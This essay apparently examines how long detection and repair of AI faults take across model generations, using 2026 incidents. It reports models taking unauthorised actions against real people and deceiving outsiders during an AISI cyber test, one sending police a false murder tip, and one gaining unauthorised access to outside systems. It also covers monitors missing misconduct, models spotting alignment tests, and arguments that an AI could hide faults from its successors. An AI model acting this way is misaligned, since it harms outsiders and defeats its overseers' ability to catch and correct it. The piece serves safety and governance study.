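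A slow loop also delays some repairs. If a repair has to go in at the start of a training run, and researchers diagnose the fault just after a run has begun, they must wait for the next one. The repaired model then appears almost two generation times after the diagnosis, or nearly a year if a generation takes six months. Repairs that can be made in post-training arrive sooner.

One check per generation is only a rough guide. Companies can test unfinished versions of a model, and overlapping projects bring smaller improvements more often. But when projects overlap, work on the next models has already begun by the time someone finds a fault in the current one.

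### How long correction took in 2026

Several incidents from 2026 suggest that a full check would be hard to complete in three months. The best documented happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July, AISI was measuring how well seven models could solve security challenges on simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

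According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to deceive people outside the test. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deployed in June, took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI did not publish its account of the causes until 23 October, 87 days after detection, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day.

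| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 25 to 28 July | Began 3 days before |
| Detection and end of all runs | 28 July | 0 |
| First public report | 4 August | 7 |
| Anthropic's results for two newer models | 9 September | 43 |
| Most of AISI's testing resumes | About 1 October | About 65 |
| Both investigations published | 23 October | 87 |

Newer models arrived before the explanation. By 9 September, Anthropic had simulated a similar incident of its own and found that Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved less often than Mythos 5. By 23 September, METR had assessed a working version of Mythos 5.2. The October investigations therefore probably contributed little to the improvement, and Anthropic may have trained some of these models before the July incident.

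If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 in 87 days. If they doubled every month, they would grow about sevenfold in that time, and investigators would be explaining a model far behind the best.

The incident also delayed other checks. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it tightened security, and could not resume most of its testing for two months, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). METR had agreed to review the incident independently but had not yet done so by 23 October.

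In a smaller incident, detection was the slow step. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). It notified the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). That was 81 days after the tip, almost as long as the whole AISI investigation, and any repair still had to be made and checked.

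Anthropic took even longer to find an incident from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to outside systems during a security test. The company missed the incident when searching about 141,000 transcripts in July and found it in August while gathering records for METR. By then, Anthropic had deployed several later models. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

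Anthropic also had to revise its first diagnosis. On 30 July it described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly written that the real internet was a simulation. Six weeks later, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. A company that acted only on the July diagnosis would have fixed the test network and left the model unchanged.

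Publication dates overstate these delays, because investigators learned things before they were published. A company facing an emergency would also work faster, and better monitoring would help. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that in this and similar incidents at several companies, "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

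Anthropic has since found that its new live monitors reliably catch the kinds of behaviour seen in its own incidents. But another set of monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the case involving Mythos 5. The reasoning described the targets as simulated, so these monitors would have classed the actions as harmless.

Checks before release can also miss faults, so a generation can go through testing without getting anything close to a full check. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview before its staff could use the model widely. It ran about 12 kinds of assessment in parallel, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card. But the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, when staff were using the model.

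### Whether repairs carry over to new situations

If a fix works only in the situations where researchers first found a fault, a model generation is used up and the fault remains. To see how widely the July behaviour occurred, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each model tried to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

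Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether this apparent repair meant that the newer models had become safer or had become better at spotting the test. The newer models recognised more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs.

Anthropic's own simulation gave a less reassuring result. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time, although they almost never attempted an attack in AISI's scenarios. The two tests count different actions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but how much a repair appears to help clearly depends a great deal on the test.

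Another of AISI's experiments suggests why a repair might fail to carry over. The researchers added up to 16 statements to the summary that Mythos 5 used as its record of the work so far, indicating that its target was a real person outside the test. The more statements they added, the more often the model answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run. Even when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

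Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not test this, because they lacked details of the training. If they are right, a developer who checked a repair by questioning the model would approve a model that still misbehaved on long, difficult tasks.

Some evidence also suggests that repairs can carry over. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to its reinforcement learning, the model showed biased reasoning less often on an evaluation that Anthropic had kept out of training. Biased reasoning had generally become less common over successive Claude models, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed the least. But Anthropic found no single root cause, so it can't be sure that the exercises removed the source.

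Later generations do not always behave better, either. In AISI's scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks rose from zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had pointed out the increase a month earlier in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might behave differently on a real network.

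### Successors and rivals

Ord worries that recursive self-improvement would make the jumps between models larger, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harmful effects of moderately powerful ones. His worry applies to the case where capabilities double six times over only two generations of models.

He also warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Extra generations would then add less chance of catching the fault. If each check had an independent 50% chance of finding a fault, two checks would find it 75% of the time and six checks, one per model, would find it 98% of the time. But if every model hid the fault in the same way, a method that failed on the first model would probably fail on the other five.

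The 2026 incidents did not go that far. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. In AISI's test, one run left accounts and instructions online that later runs found and used. One AI agent's misconduct can therefore help others, but these agents were all working on the assigned challenge, and none was building a new model.

Ord also worries that faster progress would widen the leader's advantage. A rival six months behind has a quarter of the leader's capability if capabilities double every three months, and a sixty-fourth if they double every month. A gap of that size would also make the leader's models harder to test, because testers rely on AI too. Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, used Opus 5 to run their simulations and to classify what every model did. If one company's models were far ahead of all others, testers would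 have to use either much weaker models or close relatives of the one they were testing.

People who expect gradual progress are more optimistic about finding faults in time. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that before extremely capable AI arrived, slightly less capable AI would have transformed the world. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If so, people would see weaker versions of most problems while they could still respond.

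The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this in a 2021 discussion with Christiano. He accepted that every powerful system has precursors, but doubted that they give useful warning. For example, a nuclear pile just short of sustaining a chain reaction existed only an hour before one that sustained it. He also argued that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would behave well because people might catch it, while an AI that could hide everything would be free to act. The most important fault might therefore stay hidden through every generation in which people could have corrected it.

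The events of 2026 support Christiano on one point, since serious misconduct appeared in models that caused limited damage, and researchers learned from it. But Yudkowsky's worry is harder to dismiss now that newer models often recognise alignment tests. So far, these models have written their suspicions where researchers could read them, which is far from complete concealment.

When several developers are at a similar level, there are more examples to learn from. Six of the eight models in AISI's scenarios, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, attempted an attack at least once, and Meta and Google have reported incidents with their own models. Companies can therefore take a fault found at one of them as a warning to the rest. But their models seem to share this weakness, so having several developers may offer less protection than their number suggests.

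A warning also has to arrive in time. AISI published its first report on 4 August, and by 28 September it had found that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than its predecessors. Astra's training may already have been too far along for OpenAI to act on the warning.

### Slowing down on purpose

If correction takes too long, developers or governments could slow progress in the leading models. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses at set capability levels. Limiting the pace would give more calendar time but might not add generations, because a company could save up its improvements and release them in fewer, larger jumps. Requiring a check after every doubling would guarantee six checks in six doublings, however long each generation took. The rule would also need to allow enough time for each check, since 24 hours was not enough for Mythos Preview.

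Any such rule needs a measure of capability. OpenAI proposed limits on 30 November 2026, and Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss, the measure OpenAI published for its own models, misses gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3, which is considerably more capable. Such a limit would also give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where it would not apply.

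A company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models this problem with two countries, one six months ahead. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up rather than six. That is enough time for about four consecutive investigations as long as AISI's.

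Gan also finds that slowing down at the wrong time can make a catastrophe more likely. One domestic rule in the model requires companies to do research with AI systems older than their latest, which deliberately lengthens the loop. Another caps the risk a company may take each month. Both rules make the leading country's own AI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but if the other country keeps racing, they raise the overall chance of one. They delay the leader mostly late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

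If both countries pause, neither loses ground, but each might secretly resume. In Gan's main example, computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause, so secret research gets faster even though the models stay the same. The time a follower would need to reach the frontier falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Once the follower would need less than about 6.9 months, the agreement is no longer worth the monitoring it requires.

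The agreement reaches that point after 18.9 months. If each side does safety research that the other can verify, it lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and they depend heavily on how different the two countries are. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

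The benefit of a pause depends on what researchers learn during it. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. That can be true only if lessons from today's models apply to much more capable ones. This is doubtful, because researchers can't yet tell whether a fix to Mythos 5 carried over to its immediate successors.

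A pause would also have to allow some training, because many repairs require it. Inspectors would then need to tell whether a company was repairing its model or making it more capable, and the same reinforcement learning run could do both.
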